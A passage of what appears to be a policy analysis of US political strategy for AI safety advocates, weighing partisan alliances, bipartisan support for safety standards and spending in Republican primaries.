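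An alliance with Democrats makes the most sense where Democrats can pass laws on their own, as in California. To do that in Washington, they would need the presidency, the House and either 60 senators or a majority willing to abolish the filibuster, the rule that lets a minority prolong debate. They will control the House from January, but they can't hold the presidency before 2029. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster before then, since Trump could still veto their bills. In the meantime, an alliance could produce hearings and subpoenas, which may be valuable if AI companies are hiding incidents.

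Using partisans to draw attention to an issue is the better choice when large majorities in both parties already support a specific measure and a few politicians are blocking it. Independent safety standards, which 86 percent of Americans supported in September, fit that description. An international treaty fits it less well, because Republican and Democratic voters split over international coordination in the Fox News poll. A campaign by Sanders on such an issue could easily divide voters more than it pressures Trump.

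Supporting allies in each party separately is the best choice when a bill needs votes from both parties and each has candidates who believe in it. Federal bills will need votes from both parties until at least 2029, and Republican votes are the scarce ones. Most Democrats would vote for a moderate frontier bill without new spending by advocates, so an extra dollar or meeting is probably worth more with Republicans.

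Public First's losses suggest spending that money on Republican primaries in safe seats instead. The winner of such a primary will almost certainly be in Congress the next year, even in a Democratic wave, whereas a swing-district candidate's chances depend on the national mood. The risk is that primary voters listen to Trump, who could attack a candidate for taking "doomer" money. Advocates would therefore do best to support candidates who already distrust AI companies before advocates offer to pay for ads.
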